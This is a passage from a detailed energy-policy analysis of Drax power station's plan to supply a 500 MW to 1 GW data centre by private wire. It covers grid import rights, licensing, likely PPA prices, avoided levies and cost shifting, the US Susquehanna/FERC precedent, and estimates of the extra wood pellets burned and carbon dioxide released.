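Drax is preparing a planning application for Phase 1. It would normally go to North Yorkshire Council, but a developer can ask the government to treat a large data centre as nationally significant infrastructure, in which case a minister decides. Drax would need separate permission for the buildings, cables and backup generators for another 500 MW, though the planning authority could reasonably ask now about the combined effect of the phases.

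The consultation will therefore be awkward for local people, who will be commenting on a 100 MW grid customer that matters to Drax mainly because of what might follow it. Drax and Brookfield expect to set up a voluntary community fund, separate from anything the planning authority requires. Residents may care more about how often backup engines would run, how loud they would be and where the fuel would be stored. The answers depend on the connection Drax chooses for Phase 2. The engines would mostly run for tests and emergencies if the data centre had a firm right to import from the grid, but could run much more often if it relied on an isolated unit.

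The Data Centre Covenant from the autumn Budget might speed up the project. According to Nexithon Technologies, it offers operators faster and more certain planning as well as grid access. The government expects operators to invest locally, create jobs, lower electricity bills, meet environmental standards and strengthen national security.

Drax can point to the proposed community fund and to jobs at the station. It is harder to show that direct supply from a subsidised wood-burning plant would lower bills and meet environmental standards. Drax's statement that the plan fits the criteria is its own assessment, not the government's acceptance.

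There is also some doubt about which sites can benefit. Nexithon Technologies describes the Covenant as part of a plan for five AI Growth Zones in England, Scotland and Wales, and the government had already rejected the bid to make Drax one. Meeting the criteria will do little for Drax if the faster treatment is only for the zones. But if any qualifying site can have it, the rejection harmed the project less than it seemed to in October.

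### Importing through a connection built for export

The station's 4 GW connection is the project's best asset, but Drax acquired it to export power. The same lines and transformers can also carry power in, and Gardiner said Phase 1 would use existing equipment to do so. The right to import is separate from the right to export. The network companies check whether the surrounding lines can carry exports away from the station, and separately whether they can deliver imports to it, including on cold evenings when demand is high. Stan reports that Drax is working with the grid operator, but Drax has not announced an import limit for the later phases.

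Phase 1 needs a 100 MW grid connection. If the grid must also be able to replace all the direct supply in Phase 2, the site needs 600 MW, or 1,200 MW at the size Gardiner described in February. Drax could ask for less if it always kept a second unit running or if the tenant agreed to cut its demand. It could also accept an interruptible connection, which lets the operator withhold power when the network is under strain, but then the backup might be unavailable when a unit failed.

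This weakens one of the main attractions of direct supply. The data centre would take much less energy from the grid than an ordinary customer, but it might need almost as much import capacity.

Developers are queueing for import capacity. According to Drax, contracted demand in the queue rose from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025, nearly three times Britain's peak demand, and some data centre projects face delays of up to 15 years. *The energy nexus* (2026), by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, explains that well-advanced projects waiting for new network or generation capacity are stuck in a queue with others that will probably never be built, and that the system had no way to prioritise strategically important demand. The government, NESO and the regulator, Ofgem, are trying to shrink the queue and make it harder to join, under a programme called "Curate, Plan and Connect".

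Drax should do fairly well if the new rules favour sites with land and working connections, but less well if they require planning permission or a committed customer, since it has neither. Its northern location may also help. Scotland and northern England have more than half of Britain's low-carbon generating capacity but less than a fifth of its demand, so a large customer there could use wind power that the lines south can't always carry. That is a good argument for letting the data centre import from the grid on windy days, but it does little to support direct supply, because Drax would burn wood while wind farms further north were paid to switch off.

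### Supplying a customer by private wire

A private wire is a cable that supplies a customer without using the public network. In Britain, the Electricity Act 1989 requires anyone who supplies or distributes electricity to hold a licence or qualify for an exemption. Some companies that generate power and sell it to customers on the same site are exempt. Drax's retail business already sells electricity to companies, so finding a licensed seller shouldn't be difficult.

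Ownership of the wires may be more complicated. Gardiner told investors that Drax would expect to sell "powered land", provide a PPA and invest some of its own money in the larger phases, according to MarketBeat. Drax, the joint venture or a specialist network company could own the cables, and the owner would have to show that it held the right licence or exemption. Which licence applies may depend on the voltage. Carrying 500 MW at 132,000 volts would take several circuits. A higher voltage would need fewer, but in England a line above 132,000 volts can count as transmission, which is licensed separately.

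The contracts also have to cover the hours when the private wire can't meet demand. If a unit trips and the data centre imports power from the grid, a licensed supplier must sell it that power, and the meters must record it separately from the station's own output. The PPA would need to settle who pays for the replacement power and whether Drax owes compensation if none is available.

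## Setting a price for the power and working out who pays

If Drax and a tenant ever agree a PPA, they will probably keep the price confidential, but published figures allow a rough estimate. They suggest that Drax would need far more than the market price of electricity, and that a tenant might pay it, largely because power that never crosses the grid meter can avoid charges that other customers pay.

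### What Drax would need to charge

The strike price is a reasonable starting point because the government accepted that Drax needs it. The Subsidy Advice Unit describes it as the price that covers Drax's costs plus an allowed return. Pocklington equated the original £113 in 2012 prices with £155 in 2023–24 prices, which makes the signed price of £109.90 about £151. Inflation has raised it since then. Drax's present CfD began at £100 in 2012 prices and now pays about £147, so the same indexation would put the new strike price at about £162.

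The market price is roughly half that. By mid-September 2026 Drax had sold power for 2027 at an average of £85.0 per megawatt-hour and for 2028 at £70.5. Neither figure is a reliable forecast, because the biomass part of the 2027 figure covers only January to March, when power usually costs more, and the 2028 sales total only 0.2 TWh. A round figure of £80 per megawatt-hour is good enough for an estimate.

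The gap is therefore about £82 per megawatt-hour. It would total about £360 million a year for a constant 500 MW load, which uses 4.4 TWh. The government's estimate of the subsidy is similar per unit, at £77 per megawatt-hour (£470 million spread over 6.1 TWh).

But £162 overstates the cost of running constantly. Under the 2027–2031 contract, Drax has to recover the cost of keeping four units open from about 6 TWh a year. Argus Media put the contract's 5 TWh minimum at only 43% to 52% of the station's biomass output in recent years. Spending on staff, insurance and much of the maintenance is about the same whether a unit runs for 2,000 hours or 8,000, so the fixed cost per megawatt-hour falls as output rises.

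The Subsidy Advice Unit reports the government's assessment that generating 6 TWh would take about 3.3 million tonnes of pellets, or 0.55 tonnes per megawatt-hour. The price per tonne is harder to determine from outside the company, partly because Drax's American mills sell to the station at an internal price that covers their costs plus a margin. At an assumed £160 per tonne delivered to the station, fuel alone costs £88 per megawatt-hour, which is more than the electricity would sell for on the market.

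That leaves £74 per MWh of the strike price, or about £450 million a year on 6.1 TWh, for everything else, including Drax's return. The PPA price depends on how much of this the data centre pays.

| How the data centre shares the non-fuel costs | Its share per MWh | PPA price per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| It pays for fuel only | £0 | £88 |
| By capacity (500 MW of 2,580 MW) | £20 | £108 |
| By energy (4.4 TWh of 10.5 TWh) | £43 | £131 |
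| It pays the full strike price | £74 | £162 |

If pellets cost £140 to £180 per tonne, the price of the power is £100 to £116 when the data centre pays by capacity and £126 to £136 when it pays by energy.

Drax has reason to refuse a price much below £108 per megawatt-hour. If the government cut its support in proportion to the capacity it released, Drax would lose about £87 million a year towards its non-fuel costs, or £20 for every megawatt-hour sold to the data centre. It would also give up sales in the hours when prices are highest. Between the end of July and mid-September 2026, Drax added a net 0.3 TWh to its sales at an average of £175.9 per megawatt-hour. That average overstates the selling price because it also reflects power that Drax bought back cheaply, but it gives an idea of what flexibility can earn. Drax would lose £3.3 million for every 100 hours in which it sold 500 MW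 to a tenant at £110 instead of to the market at £176.

On the other hand, the group could accept a lower price than the station's accounts suggest. In the first half of 2026, Drax's pellet business made 1.9 million tonnes and earned £64 million before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA). That is about £34 per tonne, or £18 for each megawatt-hour the station generates. The figure is only a guide because it combines Canadian and American mills and includes sales to outside customers, but some of what the station spends on wood is clearly profit elsewhere in the group. That profit is extra only if the mills couldn't have sold those pellets to someone else.

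A price of £110 to £130 therefore seems most likely, with pellet costs the largest uncertainty. In September, Drax said it had contracted nearly all the pellets the station needs from outside suppliers until March 2031, which protects the supported output. Drax may need to buy more fuel for the data centre, and a PPA could run well beyond 2031. Drax would want the price to follow the cost of pellets and the dollar, while a tenant would want a fixed price.

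### What direct supply saves the buyer

The price of delivered electricity includes network charges, levies and a supplier's margin on top of the wholesale price, so a tenant wouldn't compare £120 with £80. The table gives approximate costs for a large customer with constant demand, using 2025–26 rates for charges that change each year.

| Charge on grid electricity | Rough cost per MWh | What the money pays for |
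|---|---|---|
| Renewables Obligation | £33 | Older renewable plants |
| CfD and Feed-in Tariff levies | £10–£20 | Newer large plants and small installations |
| Nuclear levy | £3–£4 | Construction of Sizewell C |
| Climate Change Levy | £8, or under £1 with a climate change agreement | General taxation |
| Balancing charges | £10–£15 | NESO's second-by-second management of the system |
| Capacity Market | £3–£7 | Plants that stay available for tight periods |
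| Transmission charges | £1–£5 | The high-voltage network |
| Supplier's costs and margin | £1–£3 | Trading, billing and risk |

Together these add roughly £60 to £95, so grid electricity would cost the tenant about £140 to £175. At £120, direct supply looks cheap.

The Capacity Market range comes from recent auctions. In March 2026, Drax provisionally won agreements for 2029–30 at £27 per kilowatt. Buying 500 MW at that price costs £13.5 million, or £3 per megawatt-hour of the data centre's demand. The main auctions for the two preceding years cleared at £60 per kilowatt or more, which gives about £7 per megawatt-hour.

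Transmission charges are small because of how Britain collects them. One part depends on location and on demand at winter peaks, and has recently been zero across much of the north. Most of the rest is a fixed daily charge set by a site's size band. The top band has no upper limit, and even a 100 MW data centre would probably be in it. If Phases 1 and 2 counted as one site, supplying Phase 2 from the grid would therefore add little to the transmission bill. These charges rose sharply in April 2026, when the network companies began a new investment programme, but for a site this large they are still minor next to the levies.

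Direct supply doesn't automatically remove every charge, and the legal form of the sale may matter as much as the price. The Renewables Obligation falls on licensed suppliers, so the saving is clearest if Drax can sell to the data centre under a licence exemption for on-site supply. If its licensed retail business made the sale, the obligation would probably still apply, at a cost of about £145 million a year at 2025–26 rates. The obligation should shrink from April 2027, when support ends for three of Drax's units and many other early schemes, so the saving will be smaller by the time Phase 2 opens.

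The tenant would still have to pay for backup. If it bought a tenth of its electricity from the grid at £155 and the rest through a PPA at £120, it would pay about £124 on average. It would also need the import connection, batteries and emergency generators described earlier, and its supplier would charge for the risk of having to buy 500 MW at short notice when a unit trips. Even so, a deal could suit both sides.

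Opening sooner might be worth more to the tenant than any of this. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner expects developers to look for alternatives to the grid because capacity is scarce and connection dates are repeatedly delayed. At Brookfield's figure of about £20 million per megawatt, Phase 2 would cost around £10 billion, much of it for chips that lose value quickly. Each extra £10 on the PPA price would cost the tenant £44 million a year, which might be a small price for opening a year sooner. Drax can charge for that advantage only if it has power ready first, and it still has to obtain the import rights for backup.

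### Real savings and transferred costs

The tenant's savings are savings for the country only if someone burns less fuel, builds less network or does less work. Direct supply avoids some trading and billing. It also avoids losing perhaps 2% of the electricity in transmission, which is worth about £7 million a year on 4.4 TWh. It would avoid new transmission lines only if the data centre gave up its firm right to import from the grid, because the network companies have to plan for it to use that right.

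Most of the levies pay for commitments that don't change when a customer leaves. The owner of an old wind farm receives the same number of renewable certificates whether or not the data centre contributes, and suppliers recover the money from the electricity they still sell. The same is true of the Feed-in Tariff, CfD and nuclear levies.

At the rates in the table, those four charges total £46 to £57 per megawatt-hour. A 500 MW data centre that avoided them all would save £200 million to £250 million a year. If that sum were spread over the roughly 250 TWh that other customers use, they would pay up to £1 more per megawatt-hour, or a little over £2 a year for a typical household. The amount should fall as the Renewables Obligation winds down.

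Whether other customers lose that money depends on what the tenant would otherwise have done. If it would have built a grid-connected data centre elsewhere in Britain, supplying it directly leaves everyone else with a larger bill. If it would have gone to another country, other British customers are no worse off, because it would not have contributed to the levies anyway. The partners say they want to attract investment that might go elsewhere, but most large British data centre projects are waiting for grid connections, so at least some of the demand would probably have paid the levies.

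A data centre connected to the grid should pay something towards balancing and capacity charges, because it relies on the grid for stable frequency and backup. It shouldn't have to pay as much as if it imported 500 MW every hour.

The CfD levy will fund the top-ups that keep Drax's units open after April 2027. The data centre would pay about £8 million a year towards these top-ups as an ordinary grid customer. If Drax supplied it directly, it would pay almost nothing, even though it would then depend on those units more than anyone else.

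Ofgem dealt with a similar problem in 2019, when it decided to turn much of the transmission bill into fixed charges because businesses with their own generators were avoiding charges that others then had to cover. The policy levies didn't change in the same way. In 2025 Ofgem began a wider review of how customers share the energy system's costs. After rejecting regional wholesale prices that July, the government also promised to reform transmission charges. Ministers have proposed electricity discounts for data centres in some AI Growth Zones from 2027, worth up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, but Drax probably won't qualify because its bid for zone status failed.

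A long PPA that depends on today's exemptions is therefore risky. If a future government charged levies on all the electricity a large site consumed, including power from a generator next door, most of the tenant's saving would disappear. A cost-conscious tenant might then be willing to pay little more than £100 per megawatt-hour for direct supply, unless it valued the earlier opening date. The parties would have to decide in advance who bears the risk of such a change.

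### Keeping supported and private output apart

The data centre would use the units during the scarce hours that the public is paying for, as well as when they would otherwise be idle. If it used only idle capacity, as Drax implies, a fair price would only need to cover little more than fuel, since the public has already paid to keep the units open.

The strike price recovers the cost of the whole station, so a tenant that paid only for fuel would use about £87 million of capacity a year at bill payers' expense. Even if Drax charged £131, the public would still overpay unless the government also reduced its support. A high PPA price protects Drax's shareholders, but it helps consumers only if the contract passes some of the money back to them.

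Tracking the electricity is fairly easy, because meters on each unit and on the data centre's cable can record the flow every half-hour, but sharing the costs is harder. Suppose one unit runs constantly for the data centre and sends its spare 145 MW to the grid. Over a year the spare output could reach 1.3 TWh, about a fifth of what the CfD supports. The tenant would already have paid to start the boiler and keep it hot, so Drax could sell the spare power more cheaply than if it had started a cold unit, and the tenant would be subsidising the public supply. But if the unit broke down and Drax used another to serve the tenant, the public would lose output from a unit it was paying for.

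Drax also chooses when to sell, and it plans to concentrate its output in hours of high demand, according to its *Low-carbon dispatchable CfD agreement* (2025). A promise to supply 500 MW in every hour would take precedence over that plan unless the PPA allowed interruptions. Drax would then have fewer megawatts to offer in the expensive hours and might generate more of its minimum output in cheaper ones. The top-up per megawatt-hour would be the same, but the electricity consumers got for it would be less useful.

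Drax describes the profit-share threshold in terms of the station's revenue minus allowable operating costs and investment. The calculation should therefore include both the data centre's payments and its share of the costs, or leave both out, and an auditor should check how Drax divided them.

The cleanest arrangement would remove 500 MW from the supported capacity, reduce the CfD payments to match, and require the tenant to give the capacity back when the electricity system is short of power. Drax would then need at least £108 from the data centre at the assumed fuel price, and the public would stop paying for units it couldn't use.

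### The dispute over Susquehanna

American regulators have already dealt with a large data centre beside a power station. In March 2024 Talen Energy sold Amazon a data centre campus next to its Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania for $650 million, and agreed to supply up to 960 MW directly. The plant's connection agreement allowed 300 MW of demand on the site. PJM, which runs the grid across 13 states and Washington, DC, asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to approve an increase to 480 MW.

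Two utilities, Exelon and American Electric Power, objected. They estimated that other customers could pay up to $140 million a year in costs that the data centre would have met as an ordinary grid customer. Talen rejected the figure and argued that the data centre would not use the transmission network. The utilities replied that a plant and data centre synchronised with the grid always benefit from it, even when they draw no power from it.

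FERC rejected the increase in November 2024 by two votes to one, and upheld its decision the following April. The majority concluded that PJM had failed to show why the special terms it requested were necessary. FERC didn't find that $140 million of costs would shift, so the ruling is weak evidence for the utilities' number. It does show that a regulator can make the party asking for an exception justify it.

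Amazon and Talen changed the arrangement in June 2025, when they announced a larger deal for up to 1,920 MW until 2042. The power would eventually reach Amazon through the grid, and Amazon would pay for transmission. Direct supply was evidently not essential to the sale. Nuclear plants cost only around $30 per megawatt-hour to run, so Talen could charge well above its costs and still leave room for grid charges. Drax's fuel alone costs more than the market price of electricity, so avoiding grid charges matters much more to its plan.

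FERC took up the general question in February 2025 and ruled on it that December. It found PJM's rules unjust and unreasonable because they didn't set out clearly what service a data centre beside a generator would receive or what it would pay. It ordered PJM to offer new kinds of transmission service. Under one, a site contracts and pays for a fixed amount of firm grid power. Others cover supply that PJM can interrupt, including a temporary service for sites waiting for network upgrades. FERC also told PJM to limit the older rule that let customers subtract on-site generation from their demand before PJM calculated their charges.

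Paying for the right to import would suit Britain well. A data centre at Drax that wanted 500 MW of firm backup would pay for 500 MW, even if it rarely used the backup. One that kept a second unit running, or agreed to switch off, could contract for less and pay less. The charge would then reflect the most the site could demand from the grid, which is what the network companies have to build for.

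The $140 million estimate is harder to apply to Britain. PJM's customers share transmission costs largely according to their peak demand, so a big customer behind a generator's meter can shift a lot of the cost to the others. Britain's fixed charging bands limit that shift, but its policy levies make the total larger. The American estimate works out at about $33 per megawatt-hour for a constant 480 MW, while the four British levies come to at least £46. British regulators also have an extra set of costs to separate, because Drax has a support contract designed to cover the whole station's costs. Bill payers in Pennsylvania had no equivalent commitment to Susquehanna.

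### What the deal could be worth to Drax

At £120 per megawatt-hour, sales to the data centre would bring in £32 per megawatt-hour more than the assumed cost of fuel, or about £140 million a year. If the government cut the CfD payments in proportion, Drax would keep about £53 million of that before any profit share. If the government left the payments unchanged, Drax could keep nearly all of the £140 million. Over the 27 months from January 2029 to the end of the contract, the difference between the two outcomes would be almost £200 million. The terms of the permission could therefore be worth more to Drax than a £10 change in the PPA price.

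Both figures are large for this station. When Drax agreed the outline of the CfD, it aimed for £100 million to £200 million a year of EBITDA from the power station, not counting merchant sales above the collar. Data centre income would also come on top of the wider group's targets. In December 2025, Drax repeated its goal of £600 million to £700 million a year after 2027 from its existing business and listed data centres separately, among its options for growth.

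The government intends to abolish Carbon Price Support, a tax on fossil fuels burned for power, from April 2028, which could affect the return. At £18 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the tax adds about £6 or £7 per megawatt-hour to the cost of gas-fired power, which often sets the market price. Drax has not changed its forecasts, which is unsurprising because its CfD makes up for a lower market price. But a data centre buying from the grid would pay less, so Drax's offer would look less attractive.

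The other change is an extension of the Electricity Generator Levy, a tax on high power prices, beyond March 2028 and at a higher rate. Drax says the levy won't apply to the station's CfD, but a PPA with a data centre is a different kind of sale, so the levy might apply to it. If it did, even the original rate of 45% could mean a bill of about £70 million a year at a power price of £120. Drax and its tenant would need to know whether the levy applies before agreeing terms.

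After March 2031 there may be no CfD to help cover the fixed costs. If Phases 2 and 3 took 900 MW directly, they would use about 7.9 TWh a year. If selling that power were the station's only income, it would have to charge about £145 per megawatt-hour to keep all four units open. With three units open and non-fuel costs cut by a quarter, it would have to charge about £131. Selling spare power at peak times would lower the price needed. Capacity Market payments would too, but at £27 per kilowatt the 1,680 MW left over from four units would earn at most £45 million a year. A data centre could keep the station open after its subsidy ends, but probably not at a price close to today's wholesale price.

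Investors have so far put a modest value on the prospect. BFM Bourse's *Drax s'envole à Londres* reported that the shares rose nearly 8%, to 868.5 pence, on the announcement. With about 337 million shares in issue, that added a little over £200 million to the company's value. That is about four years of the £53 million Drax might keep each year if its support shrank, or a year and a half of the £140 million it might keep each year if its support stayed the same.

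## Calculating the extra generation, wood and emissions

Drax has to burn about half a tonne of wood pellets to produce a megawatt-hour, whatever price it gets for the electricity. Gardiner's point about underused capacity is true of the turbines, which already exist, but running an idle unit means burning additional wood. A unit supplying 500 MW around the clock would burn more than 6,000 tonnes of pellets a day.

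Working out the fuel for a given load takes only multiplication. Estimating how much of that fuel is extra is harder, because it depends on how much the station would have generated without the data centre.

### From megawatts to tonnes

The calculation has five steps:

1. Take the load that the data centre draws from the station, in megawatts.
2. Multiply it by the 8,760 hours in a year.
3. Multiply by average use, the share of its full load that the data centre draws over the year.
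4. Multiply by the tonnes of pellets the station burns per megawatt-hour (0.52).
5. Multiply by the tonnes of carbon dioxide that each tonne of pellets releases (1.75).

At full use, Phase 2 would draw 500 MW for 8,760 hours a year, or 4.38 TWh. To generate this, the station would burn 2.3 million tonnes of pellets and release 4.0 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from its chimneys.

The two factors come from recent records. Drax's *ESG Performance Report 2025* (2026), a yearly set of environmental, social and governance figures, says the station burned 7.74 million tonnes of fuel in 2025. The campaign group Biofuelwatch gives a figure of 7.3 million tonnes, apparently for 2024.

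| Year | Biomass output | Pellets burned | Pellets per MWh | Carbon dioxide from biomass, whole group | Carbon dioxide per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 14.6 TWh | 7.3 million tonnes | 0.50 tonnes | 13.9 million tonnes | 0.95 tonnes |
| 2025 | 15.0 TWh | 7.74 million tonnes | 0.52 tonnes | 14.1 million tonnes | 0.94 tonnes |

The station's fuel use per megawatt-hour may have changed less between the two years than the table suggests, because the 2025 total includes 0.21 million tonnes of non-woody biomass, which Drax used to call agricultural residues, and the 2024 figure may cover only wood. The choice of output figure affects the factor about as much. Drax's annual results give 15.0 TWh for 2025, but the percentages in the ESG report imply 15.4 TWh, which would lower the factor to 0.50. The government's estimate for the 2027–2031 contract, 3.3 million tonnes for 6 TWh, gives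 the highest factor, 0.55. That estimate may allow for fuel wasted in frequent starts, which a unit running steadily for a data centre would mostly avoid.

The carbon dioxide factor is less certain because Drax publishes its emissions from burning biomass for the whole group. That total presumably includes emissions from wood burned for drying at the pellet mills, so dividing it by the tonnes of pellets burned at the station gives a slightly high figure of 1.82 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of pellets.

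The carbon content of the pellets provides a check. Pellets are a little under half carbon by weight, and each tonne of carbon combines with oxygen to form 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a tonne of pellets should release 1.7 to 1.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At 1.75 tonnes per tonne of pellets, the station would have emitted about 13.5 million tonnes in 2025, leaving roughly half a million tonnes for the rest of the group.

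Biofuelwatch and Stop Burning Trees' *Response to Drax’s written evidence to the Environmental Audit Committee* (2026) cites the energy think tank Ember for emissions of over 13 million tonnes in 2024. That is about 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour, which also fits the 0.91 we get by multiplying the two factors used here.

All these figures are for emissions from the power station's chimneys. Britain's official accounts count biomass emissions at the power station as zero. Whether they should be counted as contributing to warming depends on what happens in the forests that supply the wood.

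### The fuel for 500 MW and for a gigawatt

If the grid supplies the first 100 MW, a 1 GW data centre needs only 900 MW from the station, so the table includes both sizes.

| Direct supply | Average use | Electricity per year | Pellets per year | Carbon dioxide per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 MW | 100% | 4.4 TWh | 2.3 million tonnes | 4.0 million tonnes |
| 500 MW | 80% | 3.5 TWh | 1.8 million tonnes | 3.2 million tonnes |
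| 900 MW | 100% | 7.9 TWh | 4.1 million tonnes | 7.2 million tonnes |
| 900 MW | 80% | 6.3 TWh | 3.3 million tonnes | 5.7 million tonnes |
| 1,000 MW | 100% | 8.8 TWh | 4.6 million tonnes | 8.0 million tonnes |
| 1,000 MW | 80% | 7.0 TWh | 3.6 million tonnes | 6.4 million tonnes |

Average use affects the estimates more than either factor does. With both factors at their lowest or highest plausible values, Phase 2 at full use would burn 2.2 to 2.4 million tonnes of pellets and release 3.7 to 4.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. A fall in average use from 100% to 80% would cut emissions by 0.8 million tonnes, which is more than the width of that emissions range. The 80% is an assumption. Data centres seldom draw their full rated load all year, but nobody can forecast this one's average use until it has a tenant.

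Two other details could change the result by similar amounts. If the 500 MW covers only the computers, each extra 10% for cooling and other equipment would require another 0.23 million tonnes of pellets. If the data centre bought a tenth of its electricity from the grid to cover breakdowns and overhauls, the station's supply to Phase 2 would fall to 3.9 TWh.

*Burning trees to power AI, really?* (Ernsting and Palgrave, 2025) puts the 2024 emissions of Britain's electricity sector, excluding Drax, at 48 million tonnes. Phase 2's chimney emissions would equal about a twelfth of that.

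Harvesting and processing the wood and shipping it to Yorkshire also cause emissions. Drax puts these at 87 kilograms per megawatt-hour in 2025, down from 94 the year before. At full use, Phase 2 would add a little under 0.4 million tonnes of these emissions a year. People living near the station may care more about other pollutants. If these rose in line with output, Phase 2 would add about 2,000 tonnes of nitrogen oxides and 150 tonnes of particulates a year.

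### What the station would have done otherwise

With Phase 2, the station would burn less wood than it did in 2025 but far more than it would without Phase 2. Drax could truthfully cite the first comparison and its opponents the second. The table assumes full use throughout, and its emissions figures cover only the station.

| Case | Total output per year | Pellets | Carbon dioxide | Extra output caused by the data centre |
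|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, as it happened | 15.0 TWh | 7.7 million tonnes | 13.5 million tonnes | None |
| 2027–2031 contract alone | 6.1 TWh | 3.2 million tonnes | 5.5 million tonnes | None |
| Contract plus Phase 2, supported volume unchanged | 10.5 TWh | 5.4 million tonnes | 9.5 million tonnes | 4.4 TWh |
| Contract plus Phase 2, supported volume shrinks in proportion | 9.3 TWh | 4.8 million tonnes | 8.5 million tonnes | 3.2 TWh |
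| After March 2031, open only to supply 500 MW | 4.4 TWh | 2.3 million tonnes | 4.0 million tonnes | 4.4 TWh |
| After March 2031, open only to supply 900 MW | 7.9 TWh | 4.1 million tonnes | 7.2 million tonnes | 7.9 TWh |

The 2025 baseline is the weakest of the three because it credits the project with a cut in output that is coming anyway. The station ran about two-thirds of the time that year, on support that ends in March 2027. Carbon Brief's *UK renewables enjoy record year in 2025* describes output as roughly halving to around 6 TWh under the new contract, though the fall from 15.0 TWh is about 60%.

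Until March 2031, the fairest baseline is the 6.1 TWh of output that the contract supports. If the station supplies Phase 2 in addition to this, its output and fuel use rise by about 70%. Ernsting and Palgrave of Biofuelwatch describe this case when they write that burning for the data centre would be additional to the subsidised amount.

The increase may be smaller than estimated, because the government could reduce the supported volume when it releases the 500 MW. A proportional cut would remove 1.2 TWh of supported output, so the data centre's 4.4 TWh would raise total generation by only 3.2 TWh. That extra generation would burn 1.7 million tonnes of pellets and emit 2.9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. These figures exclude emissions from the other power stations that would have to replace the 1.2 TWh.

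If the data centre's electricity counted towards the existing collar, in winter it would displace supported output without adding to the total. In summer the data centre's 2.2 TWh would exceed the supported maximum of 1.8 TWh by 0.4 TWh, so the station's yearly output would rise from 6.1 TWh to about 6.5 TWh. That would nearly eliminate the extra wood, but would leave less electricity for the public supply.

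Some merchant generation would probably have happened anyway. The average market price is below the estimated fuel cost of £88 per megawatt-hour, but the price is well above that in some hours, and the supported volume covers only about 2,400 hours with all four units at full output.

Suppose that, without a data centre, Drax would have sold 1 TWh above the supported maximum by running all four units at full output for another 390 hours. Direct supply would take 500 MW in each of those hours, or about 0.2 TWh that the station would have generated anyway. The data centre would therefore add 4.2 TWh of generation rather than 4.4 TWh, and the station's total would reach 11.3 TWh.

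The correction is larger if the merchant output would have come from one unit running for long periods, and that unit supplied the data centre instead. The whole 1 TWh would then have been generated anyway, so the data centre would add 3.4 TWh, for a total of 10.5 TWh. Drax has published no forecast of merchant output, so the main estimate includes neither adjustment, but both would reduce the extra wood.

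After March 2031 the contract no longer provides a baseline. If the station would otherwise close, everything it burns for the data centre is extra, and so is anything it burns to sell spare power from units that only the data centre is keeping open. One unit serving a 500 MW load could also export 1.3 TWh a year, which would take another 0.7 million tonnes of pellets.

Closure isn't certain. Drax told investors in February 2026 that it expected the station to play a long-term role through the 2030s. But Shanks, speaking for the government, told Parliament that unabated biomass (burned without carbon capture) "is not a long-term solution", and promised to develop low-carbon alternatives for the next decision. The station has no contract beyond March 2031, so closure is a reasonable baseline for the later years, though it gives the highest estimate of what the data centre would add.

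Most of the project's possible emissions would come after the present contract ends. If Phase 2 starts in January 2029 with a 15-year power purchase agreement and runs at full capacity, powering it would release about 9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide before the contract ends and 51 million tonnes afterwards. The permission under that contract covers only the earlier period.

### Checking the published estimates

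The highest estimate of the project's wood use appears in the Stop Burning Trees Coalition's petition on Action Network. The petition says the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a US environmental group, found that the data centre would need 4.9 million tonnes of wood a year and release an additional 8.6 million tonnes of "carbon". It doesn't give the load, factors or baseline behind the estimate.

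NRDC's figures of 8.6 million tonnes of carbon and 4.9 million tonnes of wood work out at 1.76 tonnes of carbon per tonne of wood. Wood can't release more than its own weight in carbon, so "carbon" must mean carbon dioxide. "Wood" must mean pellets, because freshly cut wood is about half water and would release much less per tonne. A constant 1 GW uses 8.8 TWh a year, so 4.9 million tonnes is 0.56 tonnes of pellets per megawatt-hour, almost the same as the government's 0.55. NRDC's numbers therefore fit a data centre that uses a constant 1 GW, all of it from the power station.

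On those assumptions, the factors used here give 4.6 million tonnes of pellets and 8.0 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 7% less than NRDC's figure. Changing the assumptions makes a larger difference. If the grid supplied the first 100 MW and the data centre averaged 80% of its full load, the station would burn 3.3 million tonnes and release 5.7 million tonnes, a third less than NRDC's figure.

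Calculating what is additional also requires a baseline. Until March 2031 Drax can ask to supply at most 500 MW directly, so it could supply a gigawatt directly only after the contract ends. All 8.6 million tonnes would be additional only if the station would otherwise have closed.

Biofuelwatch's *Drax*, a campaign briefing, estimates that the 2027–2031 contract will support burning around 3.2 million tonnes of pellets a year. The method used here gives the same figure for 6.1 TWh. Biofuelwatch is also right that the contract does not limit how much wood the station can burn.

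The briefing's 2025 figure of 7.5 million tonnes of wood pellets matches Drax's total without the non-woody material. Its figure of over 14 million tonnes of carbon dioxide for the power station that year appears to be the group-wide total, which would overstate the station's own emissions by about half a million tonnes. Biofuelwatch counts about two tonnes of freshly cut wood for each tonne of pellets, and puts the 2025 total at 144% of the UK's annual wood harvest. On the same basis, Phase 2 would take about 4.6 million tonnes of freshly cut wood a year, or about 44% of that harvest.

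Byline Times' *Keir Starmer’s Government Allows UK’s Biggest Polluter to Power AI* puts the station's emissions at 13.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year now, 6.6 million tonnes under the new contract and about 11 million tonnes with the data centre. The first figure agrees well with the station's records. The second is half the first, but the contract supports about 40% of recent output, so 5.5 million tonnes is a better estimate.

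The third figure is harder to interpret. It implies that the data centre adds 4.4 million tonnes, which is about right for 500 MW and the top of the range calculated above. But Byline Times describes a data centre of 1 GW by around 2030. With the full supported volume, a 1 GW data centre would bring emissions to about 13.5 million tonnes, as much as in 2025. For Phase 2 alone, 9.5 million tonnes is the better figure, or 8.5 million if the supported volume falls.

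### Where the pellets would come from

Drax's own mills produce more pellets than Phase 2 would need, although this does not necessarily mean they could supply the data centre. Drax's *Annual report and accounts 2025* (2026) says the group has 14 pellet plants in the United States and Canada that can make about 5 million tonnes a year. They produced a record 4.2 million tonnes in 2025, compared with the 2.3 million tonnes that Phase 2 would need.

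However, Drax already has uses or buyers for much of that output. From 2027 it expects to use about 2 million tonnes a year from its mills in the US South for the supported output alone, and to buy the other roughly 1.2 million tonnes from outside suppliers. The Canadian mills sell mainly to Asia. In 2025 the group sourced 2.83 million tonnes of pellets from Canada, of which the power station burned only 0.90 million.

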